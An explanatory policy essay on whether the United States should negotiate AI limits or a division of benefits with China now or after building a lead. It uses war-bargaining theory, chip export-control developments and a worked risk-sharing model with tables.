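# Bargaining over AI now or after gaining a lead

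## Bargaining first or leading first

A United States official who wants an agreement with China on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide when to seek it. She can offer a deal this year, while both countries have capable AI industries and nobody knows which will finish ahead, or wait until the American lead has grown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent faced a version of this choice. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, identified him as head of the US delegation to an AI dialogue with China in September 2026. The think tank expected no treaty from the meeting but wanted the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. President Donald Trump was more interested in staying ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him, from Reuters, as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

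Early bargaining means negotiating limits, shared projects or a division of benefits before any state has a clear and lasting AI lead. A lead-first strategy means securing an AI lead before negotiating, so that the leading state can set or strongly shape the terms. Both strategies involve eventual negotiation, so neither describes a government that intends to win and never negotiate.

### What the two countries could bargain over

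Under limits on development, each country gives up some progress by restricting what it builds, or how fast, in return for restraint by the other. A country that cheats gains from the first day, so the deal depends on verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping the agreement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think verification is feasible in the extreme case, a state project to build artificial superintelligence (an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks). They argue that such a project would look quite different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy.

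A shared project is an AI development effort that several states own or govern together. They bargain over money, votes and access to the results, and the state with the best technology has the most to contribute and to give up.

In a division of future benefits, the parties don't restrict AI development but agree in advance how to share what it produces. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) contains the plainest example. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can.) The United States and China agree on a fixed split of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. This deal is awkward because the winner has to hand over the other's share only after it knows that it has won.

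A single agreement could combine limits on AI with guaranteed shares of its benefits. A government sure of its share has less reason to race, and might then accept limits it would otherwise refuse.

### What each side gets without a deal

The standard way of thinking about such choices comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that war harms both sides, so two governments would do better to settle their dispute beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. A theory of war between rational states therefore has to explain what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

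His example has two states dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. Otherwise they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost.

That $30 is each state's outside option, what it expects to get if there is no deal, and neither should accept less. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to its outside option. In whole dollars, that includes every split that gives each state at least $31. The surplus is what remains after each party has received the equivalent of its outside option. Here it is $40, which equals the combined costs that the two states save by not fighting.

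Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + c_B, so the range of deals that both prefer to war has width c_A + c_B. Say the prize is $100 and war would cost each state $20. If A's chances rise from 50 to 80 percent, what A can expect from fighting rises from $30 to $60 and what B can expect falls from $30 to nothing, but the surplus from avoiding war is still $40. On these assumptions, a lead moves the range in the leader's favour but does not make a deal any easier to find.

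If two countries competing over AI don't reach a deal, they mostly keep racing, which is expensive, rushes safety work and carries some risk of war. The analogy with war is imperfect because fighting destroys part of what the states are fighting over, whereas AI development may add to it. A treaty that slows development could therefore deprive both countries of medicines and economic growth. Limits produce a surplus only if the danger they remove outweighs the benefits they delay.

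### Why rational governments still fail to agree

Fearon gave most weight to two explanations, and less to a third, that some prizes can't be divided, because states can usually make up the difference with money or other issues. The first main explanation is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other doesn't. If both states in the example are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Two rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same odds, so a disagreement this wide suggests that one knows something the other doesn't.

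A government can't easily convince a rival of its strength just by announcing it, because every government has a motive to exaggerate its strength, and sometimes a motive to hide it. In early 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had the better intelligence, and it knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. The owner of a powerful unreleased AI model is in a similar position, since a convincing demonstration may reveal how the model works.

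Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. To extend his example, suppose that the two states will not collect the $100 until next year, that their chances in a war are even today, and that A's chances will have risen to 95 percent by then. A offers an even split, payable when the money arrives. But next year A can get $75 by fighting ($95 less $20), so it will not settle for less, and B can hope for $25 at most. B can get $30 by fighting now, so it fights, even though both states would do better with the even split, because nothing today can bind A to it.

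Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out the general rule: bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus. In symbols, the condition is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining side can each secure by force, B is the value of everything there is to divide, and δ discounts the future. In the example, with no discounting, A's position improves by $45 (from $30 to $75) against a surplus of $40. Had A's chances risen only to 85 percent, it could have secured $65 by force, leaving up to $35 for B, and B would have had no reason to fight.

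Powell traced two other dangers to the same mechanism. The first is an advantage to striking first. If the first attacker has a 75 percent chance of winning, attacking first is worth $55 to either state, and a $100 prize cannot be divided to give both that much. A state that keeps negotiating risks letting the other strike first. The second danger arises when the prize is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967, because a concession today strengthens the other side's demands tomorrow. In Powell's analysis, small shifts in power need not prevent a deal, but a large jump can. Advanced chips are a prize of this sort because they supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

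None of this clearly favours bargaining first or leading first. An early deal has to hold when one party pulls ahead. Seeking a lead first means trying to shift power, which gives the declining side a reason to act while it still can.

### Decisive strategic advantage

How large the shift might be depends on whether AI can give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override all rivals. The usual argument that it can starts from the use of AI to develop AI. If today's systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a lead of a few months may widen on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the American AI company Anthropic, calls this recursive self-improvement and thinks it is already "starting to happen" across the industry. Anthropic also expects advanced AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and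 materials, which would turn a lead in AI into a lead in many other technologies of military value.

Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The gain in capability must be sudden, because other states would keep up with a gradual one by running their own projects. The new system must also defeat existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Katzke and Futerman grant these conditions to test the case for racing, without arguing that they will hold. They also note that rivals who saw the advantage coming could interfere before it arrived.

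There are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would bring lasting military dominance. If AI spreads through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country with the best model might not end up with the strongest army. In a newsletter essay, *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. Even Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

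If the doubters are right, both strategies lose some of their appeal. An early deal is less urgent because the state that falls behind can still bargain later, though on worse terms. Gaining a lead is also less valuable, since a leader that cannot override its rival can extract only moderate concessions.

### The case for each order

Forethought, a research group, makes the best short case for early bargaining, at least over the division of benefits, by comparing it to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Similarly, if two powers dislike risk and each sees an even chance of winning or losing nearly everything, both would prefer a guaranteed share to the gamble. Their joint gain from a deal is greatest when the odds are close to even, and it shrinks as the winner becomes apparent. Forethought writes of such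 deals, "We make them early, or never." It is much less sure that anyone could enforce one, and it worries that governments would be signing away enormous resources before they understood what they were worth.

Katzke and Futerman also favor early bargaining over limits, but for a different reason. They describe the contest for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only if it believes the other will. They argue that the two sides lack a way to check on each other, and that a verification regime could provide one before either gets far ahead.

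Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes the best short case for leading first. It argues that engagement on AI safety is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities, and that a lead is a prerequisite for favourable terms with authoritarian states. One reason is that a commanding lead would give Washington a means of inducing Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade. The other is that when two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate, for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead relieves that pressure. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, since it wants to secure the lead largely through tighter controls on chips, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

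The paper is weakest on how China would behave while the American lead was growing. If Beijing believed that lead was about to become decisive, it would be in the position of state B above. Katzke and Futerman think a rival in that position might risk a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres and chip plants. A lead-first strategy therefore works only if the rival does not see the danger or the lead grows slowly enough for the rival to tolerate it.

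Many people hold parts of both views. Amodei, for example, now asks AI companies to slow down. He lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps, though he says the steps need not come strictly in that order. He also says a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead.

### Leverage, trust and timing

The choice between the two orders depends mostly on three questions, which apply as well to a naval conference in 1922 as to an AI summit. The question of leverage is what each side could get, which depends on how well each would do without a deal. A lead improves the leader's position without a deal and usually worsens the follower's, so the terms shift in the leader's favor. Leverage can still fail to produce better terms, since the follower may refuse to believe in the lead or may prefer resistance to the terms on offer.

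Each side needs a reason to believe the other about its present strength and its future conduct. Forethought suggests a deal in which great powers grow in proportion to each other and punish small breaches as they occur. That works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single breach is decisive, and both value future cooperation enough to pass up a quick gain. A sudden leap in AI would mean that a single breach could be decisive.

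Advocates of both orders say that time is short, but for different reasons. Forethought fears losing the uncertainty that makes a bargain attractive to both powers, while Anthropic fears that the United States will miss its chance to build a lead worth bargaining from. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but cautioned that such estimates are uncertain. In September Trump still described the United States as ahead. A lead of months falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, unless AI's contribution to its own development makes the lead grow quickly.

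## The case for securing a lead before negotiating

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bold case for securing a lead first in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems that automate research to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argued that the first state to have such systems could find its rivals' nuclear submarines, cripple their forces by hacking and build thousands of missile interceptors. He compared the likely result to the Gulf War, in which the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

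Aschenbrenner thought that no treaty signed before that point would last. He argued that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had disarmed completely, either could have gained an overwhelming advantage through a crash programme. He expected limits on AI to be as fragile as total nuclear disarmament, because a lead of a few months might be decisive and a country could gain one by secretly restarting work.

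Aschenbrenner's alternative was for the United States to build a lead of about two years and negotiate from it. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He thought China would agree because it would know by then that it could not win.

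Advocates in 2026 ask for less. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it acts now. China would then not match a new American model from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Amodei's September essay calls for a slowdown and for measures to hold China back, including tighter limits on chips and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He wrote that those measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The quotation comes from *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays coverage from China's *Global Times*.

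The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case in its 2026 report on automated AI research. IFP wants a longer lead to give the United States "more time and leverage", but it also wants the US government to start drafting joint safety guidelines with China now. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts in the meantime. Of these advocates, only Aschenbrenner wanted to hold back the offer until victory was close.

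A lead could help in three ways. It could give American companies time to make their systems safe before China catches up. It could worsen China's alternatives to a deal, so that Beijing accepts terms it would now reject. It could also give Washington something China wants, such as chips, to offer in exchange. A lead may bring one of these benefits without the others, and using it for one can use up what is needed for the others.

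Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and talks of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Chinese developers threaten its market share with models that often cost a fraction as much, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The argument could still be right, but it is worth checking against estimates that don't come from AI companies.

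### How far ahead the United States is

Several estimates put the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. IFP estimates a gap of about eight months, based on past trends. Kyle Chan, a researcher on China at the Brookings Institution, put it at "several months or more" in written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026. A Stanford University study concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The Stanford researchers considered research output and citations as well as model performance, which may explain part of the disagreement.

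The gap in chips is far wider. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the main Chinese rival to the American chip designer Nvidia, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Individual chips differ less. In congressional testimony, FDD (2026), a think tank that opposes chip sales to China, quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Chinese executives also complain of a shortage. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business who describes limited computing resources as the "most severe problem".

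An enormous advantage in chips has produced a lead of only some months in models. IFP blames much of this on computing power leaking to China. The United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but American developers have only about ten times as much to use as Chinese developers. Chinese companies make up some of the difference by buying the Nvidia chips that Washington allows and smuggling others. They also rent American chips in data centres abroad, and may get chips from foreign factories through front companies. The White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which IFP considers the best Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

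Rising efficiency also shrinks the value of a chip advantage. IFP thinks that the efficiency of training may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes ten units of compute to train today will take one unit next year, so a country with a tenth of the compute could match today's best model in about a year. More generally, if one country has R times as much compute as another and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the lead in years is roughly

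log R / log g

With g at 10, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one year, and a hundredfold advantage gives two. The formula assumes that both countries learn of new methods at the same time and that the follower's stock of chips doesn't grow. Distillation would shorten the lead, and secrecy would lengthen it. But each extra year of lead should still require an advantage ten times larger.

IFP is more cautious about what chip controls alone could achieve. It thinks tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage to well over a hundredfold, but that this would add only "several months" to the lead. Stopping distillation might add about seven months, according to an industry estimate. Together with the current eight-month lead, that makes about fifteen months, so chip controls would have to add more than nine months to reach the two-year lead that IFP describes as the best case.

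The compute figures are uncertain too. IFP attributes its tenfold estimate to its own forthcoming work. Anthropic cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times China's compute after tightening its restrictions, whereas IFP thinks the United States has nearly that much already and could have ten times more. But China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year, and Miller (2025) told the Senate that electrical power is one of three main inputs to AI leadership and the one in which China leads. A lead of one to two years is possible, but it depends on closing several leaks at once.

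### Time for safety

Aschenbrenner wrote of the need to "cash in" parts of a lead. A country two years ahead could delay for six months at a dangerous moment, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable. A country two months ahead would probably do neither, for fear of losing its lead. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment, making AI systems act as their makers intend.

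But American companies are also racing each other. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's commentary on Amodei's essay, describes the frontier as a contest dominated by two American firms. If OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic, a year's lead over the nearest Chinese developer does little to make either company more cautious. A national lead gives them time only if they agree to slow down together or the government makes them. Amodei accepts this, and the second step of his plan is coordination among companies in democratic countries. He admits that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support.

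Using a lead to do safety work also leaves less of it for bargaining. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and devotes a year to safety while China keeps working at full speed. The United States would then negotiate with a lead of six months. The safety work may have been worth it, but the country would have given up most of the leverage it took years to gain.

That calculation may be too pessimistic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, a year's delay in the United States would shorten its lead by less than a year. But this holds only while Chinese companies depend on American models, and Anthropic and IFP want to end that dependence by stopping distillation. The more they succeed, the more each month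 of delay will shorten the American lead.

A lead also does not make Chinese AI safer. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations as of last year. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. If China reaches a dangerous capability a year after the United States, other countries have a year to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. After that they face the danger, unless someone has persuaded Chinese developers to take precautions.

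### What China might do instead of accepting

Advocates expect a large lead to reduce what China could get without a deal. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, what state B can expect from war falls from $30 to nothing as state A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent. A could then offer B $10 and expect it to accept.

But B's decision depends on its own estimate of its chances. Suppose B sees an even chance of catching up before A can use its lead. Waiting is then worth half of $30, or $15, so B turns down the $10. A deal at $20 would suit both states, but A has no reason to offer that much if it thinks B can't catch up. The larger A believes its lead to be, the less it will offer, and the more likely it is that a rival who expects to catch up will refuse.

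China may well have a different view. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". Beijing expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it accepts that its models may be somewhat worse and hopes to do better at applying AI, especially in manufacturing. A government with this plan has no reason to treat a one-year lag in models as a defeat. It would make large concessions only if it believed that AI would settle the balance of power before the ten years were up. Amodei comes close to this view when he calls the next three to five years the period when AI matters most geopolitically. Washington would therefore have to convince Beijing about the speed of AI progress as well as the size of the American lead.

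Even if China accepted the American view, it might object to the kind of deal on offer. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that Beijing will refuse any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. The Cold War gives Chinese officials a reason to be wary. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear cooperation, and the counterpart replying that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

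If China feared permanent defeat, it could also attack the American projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that a state would try to sabotage a rival that was close to dominance in AI, by hacking its projects or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. They expect the threat of such attacks to deter every power from trying for dominance. If they are right, a lead would stop being useful at about the point where it became large enough to frighten China into concessions.

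Aschenbrenner expected "a big incentive" to disable rival computing clusters before their owners gained a permanent lead, and he wanted to offer China a deal partly to prevent such an attack. But the offer would be very hard to time. China has no reason to accept second place until an American victory is clear, and once it is clear, China has a reason to strike for as long as a strike could still work. If Washington waits until no strike could succeed, China can get only what Washington chooses to give it.

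An offer made that late would also be hard for China to trust. Aschenbrenner's United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs when, by his own account, it could destroy China's military power without taking significant casualties. He dismissed early treaties because the temptation to break them would be too great. The United States would face the same temptation after a late deal, and China would be even less able to punish a violation.

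He pointed to nuclear weapons as a precedent, since the United States had offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. That bargain is a poor guide to dealing with a main rival, because the Soviet Union and China already had bombs when states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the treaty let countries that had already tested bombs keep them.

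Anthropic says little about how a lead would produce an agreement, and it cites no negotiation in which a large advantage did so. Early Chinese reactions to its approach have been hostile. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that after Amodei's essay appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Governments often denounce terms they later accept, so these statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would do under greater pressure. But they suggest that Beijing sees the safety proposals and the chip restrictions as a single plan to hold China back.

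### Chip controls as something to trade

The chips that China can't buy are the most obvious thing the United States has to offer. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). He meant this as a reason to keep the controls, but it also implies that China would value having them relaxed, and that the United States could get a great deal in return.

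So far Washington has traded access to chips for things other than concessions on AI. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some advanced AI chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. That December it approved sales of the more powerful H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). Under the August deal the two American companies paid, and China conceded nothing on AI. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was getting little for the December deal and that China didn't even want the chips.

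Chinese companies and the Chinese government seem to want different things. The companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, but NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided the chip to develop its own industry. An offer of chips is worth less to a government that would rather not depend on them, particularly if it expects Washington to cut off the supply again.

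The United States once traded an export control directly with China. In October 2025 it suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, while Beijing paused limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in missiles, drones and many other products. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes the exchange as a freeze for a freeze. The exchange shows that Washington is willing to bargain over technology controls, but also that China has leverage of its own. Washington used this concession to get relief from Chinese pressure rather than limits on AI.

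The newest control closes one of the leaks described above. In May 2026 Anthropic complained that American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, which let Chinese companies legally train models on American chips in Southeast Asia. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

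The rule applies even to some chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre that later starts to serve Chinese companies on this scale must first get American permission. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also require a licence, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the licence requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule took effect on 19 November.

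Its timing looked like a bargaining move. The department published it as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and he often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report from that day. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had led the American side in the AI dialogue with China.

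The same news report gives a domestic explanation. The Commerce Department was under pressure to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. The department's stated aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions, which would be a reason to keep the rule whatever Beijing offered. Both motives may have played a part, but the domestic one would make the rule hard to trade away, since Trump would have to defend its removal to the same critics.

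China can respond to such measures. In NDTV's report, Chan warns that Washington "has to tread carefully" because of Beijing's controls on rare earths, and notes that American data centres also rely on Chinese components. In 2025 China kept exporting rare earths in return for lower tariffs and suspension of the rule on subsidiaries, and it could offer a similar deal in return for looser chip controls. Such a deal would leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they liked.

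Amodei wants the controls to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible", in the words that NDTV quotes, and every chip offered to China in exchange for limits on AI would reduce that lead. Goldstein and Salib instead want Washington to use the threat of "throttling" China to obtain a slowdown that binds both countries. This can work only if Beijing believes that agreeing would prevent the throttling, since it would otherwise have nothing to gain by slowing down.

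The United States could also relax the controls without giving up its whole advantage. AI Frontiers proposes that Washington aim for a fixed advantage in compute and tie the quality of the chips it exports to the quality of those China makes itself. Alternatively, Washington could license Chinese companies to rent a certain amount of computing power abroad for as long as China kept to an agreement. Chips shipped to China can't be recovered, but a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer within a day. The November rule creates the licensing system that these rentals would require, although the Commerce Department designed it to keep Chinese companies out.

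### Whether the leader would still want a deal

The remaining difficulty is that an American government that feels safe may see no reason to accept limits on its own companies. Trump already describes efforts to slow AI down as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports. He can make that argument while the lead is small, and if it grew, he could say instead that slowing down was unnecessary.

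IFP gives three reasons why even a dominant United States should want an agreement. A spy who stole the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, could wipe out the lead at once. Rising efficiency will eventually put dangerous capabilities within reach of countries with far fewer chips. An accident or attack involving Chinese AI could also harm Americans. These are good reasons, but they already apply today, when China has more to offer in return and less cause to see an agreement as a surrender.

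In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, allies are joining the American side and democracies are setting the rules, but there is no point at which bargaining begins. Anthropic also doesn't say what the United States would give China in return for its cooperation, whereas Aschenbrenner specified both what to offer and when. Neither Anthropic nor IFP has said how large the lead should be before Washington stops trying to extend it and makes China an offer.

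## A worked model of a deal made while the winner is unknown

Instead of waiting for a lead, rivals can agree on terms while the winner is still unknown. In its March 2026 paper, Forethought built a small mathematical model of its proposed split of future resources between the United States and China. The model assumes that without a deal, one of them is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that both know and agree on the odds.

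### What the race is worth to each side

Each country starts with 10 units of resources. The winner of the race ends up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Both governments dislike risk, so Forethought measures the value of resources on a logarithmic scale, on which r units are worth log₁₀(r). Going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Losing is worth 0 and winning is worth 4.

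If the United States wins with probability p, the race is worth 4p to it on this scale and 4(1 − p) to China. To compare the race with an offer, each government needs its certainty equivalent, which is the sure number of units it would value as highly as the gamble. This is 10^(4p) for the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China. At even odds, both come to 10², or 100 units. The average outcome of the race is about 5,000 units, but a government this cautious would trade its chance for slightly more than 100, because it has an even chance of ending up with almost nothing.

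Subtracting both certainty equivalents from the 10,000 units gives the surplus:

S = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| US chance of winning | Worth of the race to the US (units) | Worth of the race to China (units) | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal is acceptable to both countries as long as each has a chance of winning, but it becomes very lopsided when one is very likely to win. If the United States has a 99 percent chance, it would accept no less than 91 percent of the resources, while China would accept as little as about 0.01 percent. An even split is acceptable to both as long as neither has more than about a 92.5 percent chance of winning.

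In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, the surplus stayed at $40 when the odds shifted, because it came from avoiding the costs of fighting. In this model, racing uses up no resources, and without a deal one country or the other still gets the 10,000 units. A deal therefore helps only by removing risk, and there is less risk to remove once the winner is nearly certain.

The formula also doesn't determine how the two governments divide the surplus. At even odds they could agree on any split from 1 to 99 percent, so each has much to gain by holding out for better terms.

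### The price of waiting

Forethought argues that both countries should want a deal as early as possible, even if one is already well ahead. News may raise or lower the American chance of winning, but a rational government's best estimate of next year's odds is today's odds. If both governments expected the chance to rise from 80 to 85 percent, they would already put it at 85. A move in the odds away from even reduces the surplus by more than an equal move toward even increases it, so the surplus shrinks on average as news arrives.

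Suppose the American chance of winning is 80 percent today, and news over the next year is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90 percent. (This example and its figures are not Forethought's.) The surplus today is 8,409 units. Next year it will be 9,353 units if the chance falls to 70 percent, or 6,016 if it rises to 90. The average is 7,685, so waiting reduces the expected surplus by 724 units.

The United States may still prefer to wait. If the two countries always split the surplus evenly, the United States would get 5,789 units from a deal today. A deal next year would give it either 5,308 or 6,989, an average of 6,148. China's average would fall by the same amount, from 4,211 to 3,852. Forethought suggests that China could make up the difference by offering the United States a larger share in return for signing now.

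That would work in this example, but the two countries would gain less from it than the fall in the surplus suggests. They have 10,000 units to divide whether they sign this year or next. Delay only exposes them to a gamble over the terms. The United States values that gamble as much as a sure 6,091 units, and China values it as much as a sure 3,759. Together, that is about 150 units less than they could share today. Both would gain if China added between roughly 300 and 450 units to the American share. If American officials put the chance of good news at 60 percent instead of 50, they would want about 470 units, and China would refuse.

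Advocates of gaining a lead first could reply that they mean to improve the odds, not wait for news about them. If both governments expect tighter chip controls to work, today's odds already include the effect. But if Washington expects the controls to work and Beijing doesn't, they don't share the odds needed to calculate a surplus, and the argument for signing early no longer holds.

### Changing the assumptions

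Forethought draws its conclusions from one set of numbers. The table below shows new calculations that use the same method but change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Surplus at even odds | Surplus when one side has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9,800 | 6,016 |
| Milder dislike of risk (square-root scale) | 4,900 | 1,763 |
| No dislike of risk | −1 | −1 |
| Winner gets 6,000, loser gets 4,000 | 202 | 73 |
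| Racing carries a 20% chance of ruin for both | 9,920 | 9,239 |

A risk-neutral government values 10,000 units ten times as much as 1,000. Two such governments would gain nothing from a deal, because a sure 5,000 units is no better than an even chance of 10,000. Together they would lose one unit, since the model lets the loser of the race keep 1 unit while the winner gets 10,000. If only China disliked risk, a deal at even odds would still have a surplus of about 4,900, but the United States would insist on more than half of the resources.

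The case for an early division therefore depends heavily on how cautious the two governments are. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, find it plausible that typical people are cautious about power as well as money. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. But a president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" may care more about coming first than about how much his country gets. If each government cares only about having more than the other, no division can satisfy both.

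Extra resources could also become more valuable than they are now. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of resources that buy more time to live instead of entertainment that nobody has time to enjoy. If people could buy more life, extra wealth might lose its value to them more slowly than a logarithmic scale implies.

The gap between winning and losing matters just as much. If the winner got 6,000 units and the loser 4,000, insurance would be worth very little to either country. The argument therefore has little force for anyone who doubts that AI can give one state a decisive strategic advantage.

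Disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal. If each country puts its own chance of winning at 95 percent, each wants at least 6,310 units, and there are only 10,000 to share. But cautious governments can disagree substantially and still reach terms. If each puts its own chance at 90 percent, they want at least 7,962 units between them, which leaves a surplus of 2,038. If they are equally confident, agreement becomes impossible once each puts its own chance above about 92.5 percent. For risk-neutral governments, it is impossible as soon as their two estimates add up to more than 100 percent.

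Shared danger changes the result most. Suppose racing carries a 20 percent chance of ruin that leaves each country with 1 unit, and a deal removes this danger. If the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning a race that avoids ruin, racing is worth 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.88 to it on the logarithmic scale, or 759 units, compared with 3,981 without the danger. The surplus from a deal rises from 6,016 to 9,239. If the American chance is 99 percent, the surplus rises from 879 to 8,527. Even risk-neutral governments would gain about 2,000 units between them.

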